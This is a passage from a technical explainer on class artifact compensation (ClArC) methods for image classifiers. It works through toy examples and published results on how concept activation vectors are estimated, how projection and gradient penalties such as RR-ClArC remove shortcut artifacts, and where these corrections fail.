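Anders and colleagues tested the projection on the networks trained with coloured digits, and as a control they projected out random vectors instead of the CAV. Because the colour is in the images themselves, the test samples with the artifact don't depend on the CAV. If the CAV were wrong, projecting it out would therefore fail to restore accuracy.

The random-vector control tests whether removing any direction would help, for example by making an overconfident network more cautious. It is rather easy to beat because projecting out a random vector changes little. In a layer with 100 dimensions, a vector drawn uniformly at random has an average squared cosine of 0.01 with the artifact direction, so projecting it out leaves on average 99% of the artifact's squared length in place, along with nearly everything else. The paper does not state how the random vectors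 were drawn, and vectors that follow the spread of the activations would remove more. A stricter control would be a CAV from shuffled artifact labels, or a direction along which the activations vary as much as along the real CAV. Beating a random vector shows that the CAV is related to colour, but not that it is the best direction or that the projection spares other features.

One of the ImageNet examples is the class "stole" (a kind of shawl). Anders and colleagues simulated its artifact by adding the artifact direction to the activations, and compared the logit of the true class with and without the projection.

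Rounded image corners are harder to define as an artifact than a watermark, where one can point to the pixels that should no longer affect the prediction. Corners can have different radii and colours, and they may come with a border or a plain background. A linear classifier trained on images with and without rounded corners will use whatever separates the two groups, which could include all of these features. Projecting out the resulting CAV might remove more than the corners, or miss corners that look different from those in the labelled images.

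Besides ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images, and Adience, a set of face photographs. The orthogonality assumption matters a great deal in both. The colour of a lesion can be relevant to a diagnosis, so a direction that captures a coloured object next to the lesion might overlap with a legitimate clue. In faces, a direction for an accessory or piece of clothing might overlap with features that indicate age. Researchers can add digits of any colour to a test set, but it is much harder to obtain images of the same patient's skin with and without the artifact.

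### Testing with the vector that was projected out

A recovered logit in the "stole" test is weak evidence, because the test used the artifact direction both to simulate the artifact and to remove it. Since $g_-(a + cv) = g_-(a)$, adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations cannot change the corrected network's output. If the added and projected vectors are identical and act at the same layer, the recovered logit is the corrected network's logit for the original activations. Any gap between it and the uncorrected network's logit for the same activations comes from removing these samples' own variation along $v$, and does not measure how much of the artifact remains.

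If adding the direction lowers the uncorrected network's logit, this shows that the network responds to the direction. But the logit would then recover with any vector, even a random one, as long as the test adds and then removes the same vector.

The overlapping direction in the constructed example shows that this test can be misleading. Adding 2.5 times (0.6, 0.8) to the clean A sample gives (2.5, 2), and the projection returns it to a logit of +0.256, exactly the value for the clean sample, so the correction passes this test. But the real artifact moves the sample to (1, 2), where the corrected head misclassifies it.

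To guard against this, Anders and colleagues used heatmaps to check that the CAV represents the artifact. If the "watermark" CAV responded to cardboard, for example, the heatmap would highlight the box instead of the watermark's characters, and a person would notice.

A direction that is mostly right is much harder to catch with a heatmap. For the A sample with the artifact, the component along (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2, of which 1.6 comes from the artifact and 0.6 from the true signal. A heatmap of this component would put 73% of the relevance on the artifact. Most people would take that as confirmation, even though this direction made the correction fail. The heatmap also can't reveal parts of the artifact that the network represents along other directions, because it traces only what contributes to $v$. For rounded corners, it is also hard to decide which pixels should light up.

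A somewhat better test would add a second CAV, estimated from separate images. This would reveal random errors in the first estimate, but not errors that both estimates share, such as too many B samples in the clean group. The only test that does not depend on a CAV uses images with the actual artifact, either pasted in or found in the data, as with the coloured digits.

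## Penalizing the output gradient along the artifact direction, 2023 (RR-ClArC)

A-ClArC and P-ClArC both change activations, which affects all classes at once, and A-ClArC reduces the model's reliance on the artifact only indirectly. Dreyer and colleagues designed RR-ClArC to avoid both limitations by adding a measure of this reliance to the training loss. They released it as a preprint in August 2023 and published it in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2024.

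### The older penalty on input gradients

The idea of penalizing a gradient comes from RRR, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed for networks that give correct answers on the basis of irrelevant features. Someone first marks the irrelevant pixels of each training image with a mask $M$. RRR then fine-tunes with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i \left( M_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2,$$

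where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much a small change in pixel $i$ would change the output. The penalty pushes it towards zero inside the mask and leaves it alone elsewhere.

This works well for a timestamp, provided someone draws the masks. For the shirt collars in their face photographs, Dreyer and colleagues instead generated the masks automatically by computing a heatmap of the CAV for each image and keeping everything above a threshold.

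Two of their other artifacts have no location. In the hand radiographs, they brightened every pixel by replacing its value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 255, with $0.7v + 76.5$. In the skin lesion images, they hid a text message in the last two or three bits of the pixel values. This changes a value by at most 7, so a person can hardly see it. The correct mask for either artifact covers the whole image, so RRR also penalizes the network for responding to bones and lesions.

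The constructed example shows the problem if we treat $s$ and $u$ as two pixels and, for simplicity, penalize the logit's gradient. With a mask over both pixels, the penalty is $1.0^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$. One gradient step on the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.25 halves both weights, to (0.5, 0.4). The logit of the B sample with the artifact drops from +0.6 to +0.3, so the prediction is still A. Further steps would shrink the logit without changing its sign.

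Dreyer and colleagues found that, in real networks, a mask over the full image tends to steer the model towards a few arbitrary features. For VGG-16 on the radiographs, the best $\lambda$ on the validation set was only 0.05, and RRR did no better than the Vanilla model on brightened images.

### The penalty as a directional derivative

RR-ClArC replaces the mask with the CAV $h$, so it penalizes one direction in activation space instead of a set of pixels. For a head with a single output, the loss is

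$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \left( \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h \right)^2.$$

The product inside the brackets is a directional derivative. It is the limit of

$$\frac{\tilde f(a(x) + \epsilon h) - \tilde f(a(x))}{\epsilon}$$

as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, or in words, the rate at which the output changes when one adds a little of the artifact to the activation. Squaring it means that an artifact counts equally whether it speaks for a class or against it.

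In the constructed example, the derivative along $h = (0, 1)$ is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.64. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights $w$ is $2(w \cdot h)h = (0, 1.6)$. A step on the penalty alone, again with $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.25, gives

$$(1.0,\ 0.8) - 0.25 \cdot (0,\ 1.6) = (1.0,\ 0.4).$$

The B sample with the artifact now has a logit of $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$, so the head assigns it to B. Unlike the A-ClArC step, this step needed no B sample with the artifact and did not change the weight on the true signal. Each further step of this kind halves the artifact's weight again.

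The cross-entropy loss works against the penalty because Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune on the original training data, where the artifact still indicates its class and relying on it improves the fit. A-ClArC avoids this by changing the data. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of clean A samples, A samples with the artifact and clean B samples, and that the weight on $s$ stays at 1 and the bias at 0. The loss and the penalty then balance at an artifact weight of about 0.08 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.009 for $\lambda = 10$. A finite penalty leaves some reliance on the artifact, roughly inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

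### A training step

For each batch of training samples, RR-ClArC goes through these steps:

1. Pass the samples through the frozen layers up to layer $l$ to get the activations $a(x)$.
2. Pass the activations through the head and compute the cross-entropy loss from the class scores.
3. Combine each sample's class scores into a single number and backpropagate from it to layer $l$, which gives the gradient with respect to the activations.
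4. Take the inner product of this gradient with $h$, square it, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the loss.
5. Differentiate the total loss with respect to the head's weights and update only those.

The backward pass in step 3 stops at layer $l$ instead of continuing to the pixels as in RRR. This is the main reason RR-ClArC lengthens training less than RRR does (by about 20% against 73% for VGG-16). Step 5 differentiates a gradient, so the software must record the partial backward pass as part of the computation. For a convolutional layer, the gradient has one value for each position in each channel, while the CAV has only one per channel, so an implementation has to combine each channel's values across positions, for example by adding them up.

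Freezing the earlier layers keeps $h$ valid, as in A-ClArC, and prevents the model from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its features. If the feature extractor could change, it could double its output $u$ while the head halved its weight on $u$ to 0.4. The penalty would fall from 0.64 to 0.16, but all predictions would stay the same, including the wrong one. Dreyer and colleagues consider the freezing a limitation, but note that one could in principle fine-tune all layers on clean data after the correction.

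### Random signs on the class outputs

A classifier with $k$ classes has $k$ outputs, and step 3 must reduce them to one number. Dreyer and colleagues multiply the class scores by a vector $m$ and add them up, so that the penalty becomes

$$L_{RR}(x) = \left( \nabla_a \left[ m \cdot \tilde f(a(x)) \right] \cdot h \right)^2.$$

Setting one entry of $m$ to 1 and the rest to 0 restricts the correction to a single class. Setting every entry to 1 targets all classes, but then the artifact's effects on different classes can cancel each other out.

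The constructed example has this problem in an extreme form if each class has its own score, $0.5s + 0.4u$ for A and $-0.5s - 0.4u$ for B. The difference between the scores is the original logit, so the predictions are unchanged. But the scores always sum to zero, and so do their gradients. With $m = (1, 1)$ the penalty is therefore zero from the start, although the artifact still turns a B into an A.

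Dreyer and colleagues instead draw each entry of $m$ at random from $-1$ and $1$, separately for every sample. In the example, the two signs agree half the time and the penalty is 0. Otherwise the contributions add up to 0.8 or $-0.8$, and the penalty is 0.64. The average is 0.32, which equals $0.4^2 + 0.4^2$. The same holds for any number of classes. If $d_i$ is the derivative of class $i$'s score along $h$, then

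$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \sum_i m_i d_i \right)^2 \right] = \sum_i d_i^2,$$

because the product of two different entries of $m$ is as often $-1$ as $1$. On average, then, the penalty counts the artifact's effect on every class separately. It takes one backward pass to do so, where computing each $d_i$ on its own would take 1,000 for ImageNet.

In practice, the random signs helped less than this argument suggests. Dreyer and colleagues found them only slightly better than $m_i = 1$ on VGG-16, probably because all classes share the hidden layers in VGG-16's head. Where the contributions do not cancel completely, even a penalty on the plain sum can weaken the hidden neurons that respond to the artifact, and this affects every class.

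### Penalty and projection in a linear head

For a linear head with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the penalty is $\lambda (w \cdot h)^2$ for every sample. As $\lambda$ grows, $w \cdot h$ goes to zero. P-ClArC also leaves the head with no weight along the CAV $h$, but it only deletes that component of the weights and shifts the bias to match. Fine-tuning with a very large $\lambda$ can adjust the other weights and the bias to best fit the training data while keeping the weight along $h$ at zero.

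This matters when the directions of the artifact and the true signal overlap. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the artifact shifts activations by (1.5, 2) and the CAV correctly points along (0.6, 0.8). Every weight vector perpendicular to the CAV is a multiple of (0.8, -0.6). Projection gives (0.256, -0.192), which classifies everything correctly but with only about a quarter of the original margin. Fine-tuning can scale this up to (1.0, -0.75), which restores the logits of +1 and -1 whether or not the artifact is present. The oblique projection would give the same weights.

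Refitting can even compensate for a wrong CAV. If the artifact only adds 2 to $u$ but the estimated CAV is still (0.6, 0.8), projection misclassifies the A samples with the artifact. A head with weights (0.8, -0.6) and a bias of 0.6 satisfies the same constraint and gets all four kinds of sample right:

| Sample | Logit after projection | Logit after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| A, clean | +0.256 | +1.4 |
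| A, with artifact | -0.128 (wrong) | +0.2 |
| B, clean | -0.256 | -0.2 |
| B, with artifact | -0.64 | -1.4 |

The training data contain three of these four kinds, which is enough to fit such a head. But the head still relies heavily on the artifact. Its weight on $u$ went from +0.8 before the correction to -0.6 after it, so the artifact is now evidence for class B. The penalty is nevertheless zero, because the inner product of (0.8, -0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is zero. Better accuracy on artifact samples therefore does not prove that a model ignores the artifact.

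### Choosing λ

Dreyer and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 50 to $10^{12}$ and kept the best one on a validation set for each network and dataset. Dreyer and colleagues list the following choices for RR-ClArC:

| Network | Radiographs | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | $10^8$ | $5 \cdot 10^8$ | $5 \cdot 10^5$ | $5 \cdot 10^8$ |
| ResNet-18 | $5 \cdot 10^9$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^4$ | $5 \cdot 10^8$ |
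| EfficientNet-B0 | $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ | $5 \cdot 10^9$ | $5 \cdot 10^5$ | $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ |

For comparison, a software implementation of RRR documented in Critical Data's *Explanation Regularization* has a default $\lambda$ of 1. The penalty can stay small even with RR-ClArC's very large values of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ multiplies the squared inner product of the gradient and the CAV. If the inner product is 0.001, its square is $10^{-6}$, and a $\lambda$ of $10^6$ adds only 1 to the loss.

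The size of $\lambda$ also depends on the length of $h$. Making $h$ ten times longer multiplies the penalty by 100, so $\lambda$ would have to be 100 times smaller to compensate. The formula that Dreyer and colleagues give for the signal-CAV sums contributions from all labelled samples and does not scale the result to unit length. If the penalty uses this formula's $h$, duplicating every labelled sample would double $h$ and quadruple the penalty. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one network or dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another, and the values in the table differ by a factor of ten million within the ResNet-18 row alone.

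Users therefore have to search for a suitable penalty strength. Dreyer and colleagues tested 22 values, each requiring its own fine-tuning run, so the search can add far more computation than the extra 20% per run. It also requires some validation samples in which the artifact appears with the wrong class, because accuracy on clean images, where the artifact is absent, gives little reason to prefer a strong penalty to a weak one.

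With VGG-16, increasing $\lambda$ improved accuracy on the biased test set up to a point, after which accuracy fell. The artifact's relevance in the heatmaps was lowest near that point, and beyond it the heatmaps for radiographs and skin lesions no longer made sense. Dreyer and colleagues expect such damage when the CAV is not perfectly aligned with the artifact or when useful features lie partly along the same direction, because a strong penalty then suppresses those features too.

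Another possible cause is that the optimization becomes unstable. In the constructed example with a learning rate of 0.25, one step with $\lambda = 2$ sets the artifact's weight to zero. With $\lambda = 4$ the weight alternates between 0.8 and -0.8, and with $\lambda = 8$ it goes from 0.8 to -2.4, then to 7.2, and keeps growing in magnitude. The results for different training lengths are at least compatible with this. Weak penalties needed more epochs to take effect and stronger ones had converged after one epoch, but with very strong penalties accuracy got worse the longer training continued.

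Dreyer and colleagues also varied the form of the penalty, again on VGG-16. Replacing the logits with the sum of log-probabilities, as in RRR, strongly increased clean accuracy on the radiographs but failed to unlearn the timestamp in ImageNet. This version also mixes all classes, so it cannot target a single one. Squaring the inner product, taking its absolute value or using the cosine of the angle between gradient and CAV made no significant difference. The cosine does not depend on the length of either vector, which should make $\lambda$ easier to carry over from one model to another. The choice of CAV mattered more, and signal-CAVs gave the highest biased accuracy.

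### Small steps and large artifacts

In a nonlinear head, the gradient varies with the activation, and the penalty constrains it only at the training samples' activations. A real artifact moves an activation a long way, possibly through regions with no training samples.

To see what can go wrong, suppose the head in the constructed example computes

$$s + 1.6\,\big[\max(0,\ u - 0.5) - \max(0,\ u - 1.5)\big].$$

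The second term is a ramp that two ReLU neurons can produce. It is 0 up to $u = 0.5$, rises to 1.6 at $u = 1.5$ and stays there. All training samples have $u = 0$ or $u = 2$, where the ramp is flat, so the penalty and the latent sensitivity are both zero. Yet the B sample with the artifact still gets a logit of $-1 + 1.6 = +0.6$, the same as before the correction.

P-ClArC would correct this head, because it sets $u$ to 0 whatever the shape of the function. The error would also raise A-ClArC's training loss, which includes B samples at $u = 2$. For RR-ClArC, the failure is less likely on real data, because artifacts vary in strength and some samples would probably lie on the ramp, where the penalty would flatten it. But the classification loss favors a head that keeps the total rise, since the artifact still helps to predict class A in the training data.

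### The objection to correcting a model through its loss

Before RR-ClArC existed, Anders and colleagues had objected to methods of this kind, such as RRR, which add a term for explanations to the loss. They pointed to research showing that one can manipulate a network so that its heatmaps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same, and concluded that such methods have no general guarantee of correcting which features a model uses. Three of them, Anders, Samek and Lapuschkin, later co-wrote the paper that introduced RR-ClArC.

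The objection has little force for a linear head along the direction $h$. The gradient is the same everywhere, so if its product with $h$ is zero, no step of any size along $h$ can change the output. However, $h$ may miss part of the artifact, as in the refitted head above. The objection does apply to a nonlinear head. The ramp, for example, has zero penalty at every training sample, yet the predictions are unchanged. It is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning would produce such a head. The manipulations that Anders and colleagues had in mind deliberately preserve the predictions, whereas RR-ClArC only has a classification loss that happens to reward the shortcut.

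The measurements by Dreyer and colleagues give partial evidence that the penalty changes more than the gradients. A change in the gradients alone would lower latent sensitivity but leave accuracy on artifact samples the same. For VGG-16 on the radiographs, latent sensitivity fell by 92%, and the gap between clean and biased accuracy also shrank, from 29 percentage points to about 1.

On the skin lesions, however, the gap in VGG-16 shrank only from 41 points to 17, even though latent sensitivity fell by 97%. The hidden message barely alters the image, so it can't have covered much useful information, and most of the remaining gap must come from the network's response to the message. The drop in sensitivity along $h$ therefore greatly overstated the success of the correction. In EfficientNet-B0 on the face photographs, sensitivity fell to zero after rounding, but the collar's share of the heatmap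 relevance fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, a difference not much larger than the standard errors.

The remaining gaps could arise because the penalty does not control large steps along $h$ or because $h$ does not capture all of the artifact, and these results do not distinguish between the two. If large steps were the main problem, we would expect VGG-16 to have the largest gaps, because several nonlinear layers follow its last convolutional layer, while the other two networks have little more than an averaging step and one linear layer. VGG-16 does have the largest gap on the skin lesions and on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-B0 has a larger one on the radiographs, and both other networks have much larger ones on the faces. The layers after the last convolution therefore cannot fully explain the gaps.

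## How the artifact direction is estimated and what a wrong one does, 2022 to 2025

Every variant of ClArC except A-ClArC in pixel space relies on a concept activation vector (CAV), and a correction along the wrong direction can leave the artifact's effect unchanged. The CAV usually comes from a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine (SVM). The classifier can separate activations with the artifact from those without it very well and still produce a CAV that points in the wrong direction.

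### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Suppose the activations of class A in the constructed example vary around their averages, which are (1, 0) without the artifact and (1, 2) with it. The noise has a variance of 1 in each component and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so a sample with an unusually high $s$ also tends to have a high $u$. The artifact still moves activations only along (0, 1).

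A classifier that uses only $u$ would put its threshold at 1 and, if the noise is normally distributed, get 84% of the samples right. Using $s$ as well to estimate the noise in $u$ can improve on this. For example, a sample at (2.5, 1.5) has a $u$ above the threshold, which suggests the artifact. But its $s$ is 1.5 above average, so noise has probably raised $u$ by about 1.2. Subtracting that leaves 0.3, which is closer to 0 than to the 2 that the artifact would add, so the sample is probably clean.

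The best linear separator makes this adjustment for every sample by subtracting $0.8s$ from $u$, so its weight vector points along (-0.8, 1). This reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises the accuracy to 95%. However, the cosine between (-0.8, 1) and the true shift is only 0.78, because the separator gives $s$ a large weight even though the artifact does not affect $s$.

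The head's weights are (1.0, 0.8), and their dot product with the CAV (-0.8, 1) is $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$, so projecting out this direction changes no logit. The RR-ClArC penalty and its gradient are also zero before any training, so the penalty does not change the head either. Latent sensitivity along this CAV is zero too, which would suggest that the network never used the artifact. But the artifact still raises the logit by 1.6 and changes the prediction from B to A.

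This is an extreme case by design, because the correlation of 0.8 exactly matches the head's weight on $u$. Other correlations give other errors:

| Correlation of the noise | Best separator | Cosine with the true shift | Head's weights after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) |
| 0.5 | (-0.5, 1) | 0.89 | (1.12, 0.56) |
| 0.8 | (-0.8, 1) | 0.78 | (1.00, 0.80) |
| -0.8 | (0.8, 1) | 0.78 | (0.22, -0.18) |

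At a correlation of 0.5, 70% of the artifact's weight remains after the projection, even though the CAV looks quite accurate. The last two rows have the same cosine, but one correction does nothing and the other removes most of the true signal, as when the artifact and signal directions overlap. How well a correction works therefore depends on both the cosine and how the head uses the direction of the error.

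Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that linear classifiers generally tend to do this. In the example, if the separator has weight 1 on $u$ and weight $c$ on $s$, the averages of the two groups differ by 2 whatever $c$ is, but the variance within each group is $1 + 1.6c + c^2$, which is smallest at $c = -0.8$. For logistic regression, they show that reducing the variance while keeping the averages the same always increases the expected log-likelihood, so training favours the tilted direction. Their proof for SVMs is less convincing because it assumes perfectly separable groups and a large sample, and with normally distributed noise the groups will eventually overlap as the sample grows. But the argument for logistic regression needs only a convex loss, and the usual SVM loss is convex.

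Differences in scale between channels can also make a classifier's direction differ from the artifact's. If an artifact shifts two channels equally, by (1, 1), and the noise is equal and uncorrelated, logistic regression finds the correct direction. If the second channel's values were ten times larger, the artifact would shift activations by (1, 10), but the classifier would need only a tenth of the weight on that channel, so its direction would be (1, 0.1). The cosine between these two directions is about 0.2. Rescaling the channels before training avoids this error, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

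### The covariance with the label

The signal-CAV avoids both problems by reversing the regression. A classifier predicts the artifact label from all channels together, whereas the signal-CAV measures how much each channel changes with the label, one channel at a time:

$$h_{\text{signal}} = \sum_{(x,t)} (a(x) - \bar a)(t - \bar t),$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation and $\bar t$ the mean label. With $n_1$ artifact samples and $n_0$ clean ones, the sum equals

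$$\frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1 + n_0}\,(\bar a_{\text{art}} - \bar a_{\text{clean}}),$$

so the signal-CAV points from the average clean activation to the average artifact activation. It is the same difference of averages as in the simplest forward artifact model of Anders and colleagues. In the example with correlated noise, the averages are still (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the difference points along (0, 1). The noise affects the estimate only through sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

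The pattern-CAV adapts an idea from neuroimaging. As Pahde and colleagues recount, Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the weights of a linear classifier mix the signal of interest with "distractors", which are anything else in the data that helps to isolate the signal. A large weight on a brain sensor therefore does not show that the sensor picks up the signal. Haufe and colleagues proposed estimating a "signal pattern" by regressing the measurements on the label. The first version of *Navigating Neural Space* by Pahde and colleagues, titled *PatClArC* and dated 2022, applied this to ClArC and called the result a pattern-CAV. Dreyer and colleagues adopted it in 2023 under the name signal-CAV, and later versions of *Navigating Neural Space* added tests with RR-ClArC.

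The signal-CAV has no settings to tune, while an SVM's direction depends on its regularization strength and, with little data, on the random seed. The signal-CAV is the better choice for removing an artifact's effect, but the SVM is better for detecting the artifact, for instance to find more watermarked images. In the example, a threshold along (0, 1) classifies 84% of the samples correctly, compared with 95% for the separator.

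### Checking a CAV against a known artifact

Dreyer and colleagues tested the directions on artifacts that they could insert themselves: the timestamp, the brightening and the hidden message. For each image $x$ they made a copy $\tilde x$ with the artifact and computed the change in activations, $\Delta a(x) = a(\tilde x) - a(x)$. The overall alignment is the cosine between the CAV and the average change $\overline{\Delta a}$,

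$$\bar s = \frac{h \cdot \overline{\Delta a}}{\|h\|\,\|\overline{\Delta a}\|}.$$

On VGG-16, signal-CAVs reached over 90%, while CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60%. The other two networks showed a similar pattern. Alignment with the changes in individual images was lower for every type of CAV, partly because some images, such as radiographs that were already bright, hardly change.

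At a cosine of 0.9, projection leaves 44% of the average shift's length, compared with 80% at 0.6. Even the better CAVs in this test therefore miss a considerable part of the artifact, though how much this matters depends on the head.

For all three inserted artifacts, the heatmaps of every type of CAV highlighted the artifact about equally well, although the CAVs' alignments differed greatly. The heatmaps differed visibly only for the shirt collars in the face photographs, where the SVM and ridge CAVs also highlighted parts of the background. The heatmap check that Anders and colleagues relied on can therefore miss a bad CAV in real networks too.

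The classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a CAV matches the artifact direction. Pahde and colleagues compared SVM-CAVs and signal-CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 on three datasets. The signal-CAVs were better aligned with the artifact direction at every layer, but the SVM-CAVs better separated samples with the artifact from those without it, so choosing the CAV that best detects the artifact would have favoured the less accurate direction. Rescaling the channels improved the SVM-CAVs' alignment, but it remained worse than that of the signal-CAVs.

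These tests suit the signal-CAV particularly well. If researchers insert an artifact into randomly chosen images, the images with and without it are otherwise alike on average. The difference between the two groups' average activations then converges to the average change the artifact causes, which the test treats as the truth. This convergence isn't guaranteed for natural artifacts, because images with and without them may differ in other ways.

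A wrong CAV also distorts measurements of what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues showed this with computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as red wings of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could recognize a class only by its defining part, and the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, signal-CAVs gave the most extreme score possible in every class, while classifier-based CAVs gave less decisive scores. For some images with a defining wing, the SVM-CAV gave VGG-16 a negative sensitivity because noise from other parts of the image outweighed the wing's positive contribution. With ResNet-18, all types of CAV gave perfect scores.

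### What the choice of CAV does to a correction

The advantage of signal-CAVs that Dreyer and colleagues found for RR-ClArC on VGG-16 held for all three inserted artifacts, in line with the alignment test. Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison on all three networks, with brightened radiographs and with skin lesion images in which 1% of the melanomas had a timestamp. They reported the following accuracies when every test image had the artifact:

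| Network | Images | Vanilla | RR-ClArC with SVM-CAV | RR-ClArC with signal-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Radiographs | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | Skin lesions | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 | Radiographs | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | Skin lesions | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Radiographs | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin lesions | 55% | 54% | 61% |

The signal-CAV did better in five of the six comparisons. The difference was largest for VGG-16 on the skin lesions, where the timestamp's share of the heatmap relevance fell from 62% to 26% with the signal-CAV but only to 55% with the SVM-CAV.

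The exception is ResNet-18 on the radiographs, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact direction. Clean accuracy neither confirms nor rules this out, as it was almost the same for both CAVs (74% and 75%). On the skin lesions, ResNet-18's clean accuracy dropped from 84% to 76% with the signal-CAV, compared with 82% for the SVM-CAV. A poorly aligned CAV can also reduce clean accuracy. On the radiographs, VGG-16 lost 9 points with the SVM-CAV and none with the signal-CAV.

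Some of the differences may come from the choice of $\lambda$. Pahde and colleagues tried values up to $5 \cdot 10^9$, and they selected that maximum for the SVM-CAV with EfficientNet-B0 on the radiographs and for the signal-CAV with ResNet-18 on both of its datasets. A stronger penalty might have worked better in these cases. Dreyer and colleagues had chosen a value a hundred times larger for EfficientNet-B0 on the radiographs, so the SVM-CAV's 50% there may understate what it can achieve.

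The advantage was much smaller for artifacts that occur naturally in skin lesion images. For VGG-16, accuracy with a pasted ruler was 72% without correction, 74% with the SVM-CAV and 79% with the signal-CAV. With a band-aid, it was 78% with the SVM-CAV and 79% with the signal-CAV, and with a skin marker the two CAVs did equally well. ResNet-18's accuracy with the band-aid was 79% with or without correction, and EfficientNet-B0's fell from 82% to 79% with the signal-CAV. Pahde and colleagues attribute this partly to the band-aid's small effect on these two networks, which leaves little to correct. They also cut out the real artifacts with automatically generated masks, which are prone to errors.

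### Correlated features and artifact labels

Signal-CAVs correct for noise unrelated to the artifact label, but not for other features that occur together with the artifact. If watermarked cartons usually stand on a white background, the background is part of the difference between the averages, however many images one collects. Anders and colleagues had already acknowledged that a successful logit test shows only that a CAV describes "some" feature specific to the class.

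Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined how far correlated features can carry a classifier. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they went through these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run it on further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
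3. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new images, half of which contain the object.

Although the second classifier never saw the object in training, it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers probably get much of their accuracy from correlated features, such as the pasture around a horse.

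Part of this result could come from how the false positives were selected. Suppose a classifier responds only to $u$, as it should in the constructed example. Its false positives are clean samples that noise has pushed to a high $u$. A second classifier trained on them would also learn to respond to $u$, so it would detect the real artifact without using any correlated feature. High accuracy and a high cosine are therefore possible even when the first CAV is correct.

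In another test, which does not have this weakness, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, and that of signal-CAVs, used as classifiers, from 80% to 54%. A drop almost to chance suggests that both types depended heavily on the background, although artificial backgrounds may also confuse a network for other reasons. The accuracy of CAVs trained to match a mask of the object fell only from 63% to 59%, but these CAVs require the kind of mask that ClArC is meant to make unnecessary.

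Summing each channel over all positions before computing the CAV raised the accuracy on new backgrounds from 55% to 57% for ordinary classifiers and left signal-CAVs at 54%. This gives some support to a similar choice by Dreyer and colleagues, who kept only each channel's maximum. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* says that they gave no reason for this choice and presumes that they wanted to reduce noise.

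For ClArC, the choice of labelled images therefore matters as much as the formula. Suppose 90% of the watermarked cartons have a white background, but only 30% of the clean ones do. The signal-CAV then includes 60% of the shift that a white background causes, so a correction would also make the network less sensitive to backgrounds. Choosing clean cartons so that 90% of them have a white background would cancel this part, but adding a few counterexamples would not, because each has little influence on an average. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that signal-CAVs did well with few images but hardly improved with more, whereas ordinary classifiers kept improving.

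They also suggest that signal-CAVs may be suited to removing biases because they capture everything correlated with the concept. This would help if the correlated features are also irrelevant, such as a border that always comes with the watermark, but it would do harm if they are legitimate clues. For example, a band-aid might appear mostly next to harmless moles of a certain colour, and a dermatologist would not want the network to ignore that colour.

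Random labelling errors do less harm. If a fifth of the samples in each group belong in the other, the average $u$ in the constructed example is 1.6 in the artifact group and 0.4 in the clean group. The difference shrinks from (0, 2) to (0, 1.2) but keeps its direction. P-ClArC would still set $u$ to 0.4 instead of 0, because it takes its target from the clean group. Systematic errors are worse. If the labels come from heatmap clusters, and the clustering misses watermarks on dark boxes, the CAV will include part of the difference between light and dark boxes.

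None of this is necessary when one can paste the artifact into images. The average change $\overline{\Delta a}$ from the alignment test estimates the direction, and everything else in the image cancels because the copies with and without the artifact share it. Artifact labels matter most for artifacts like shirt collars, which are hard to add to a photograph, and the alignment test is not available for those either.

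## The variants compared on cost, accuracy and remaining reliance, 2023 to 2025

When Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC, they compared it with A-ClArC, P-ClArC and RRR. They corrected VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each of four datasets, for twelve cases in total.

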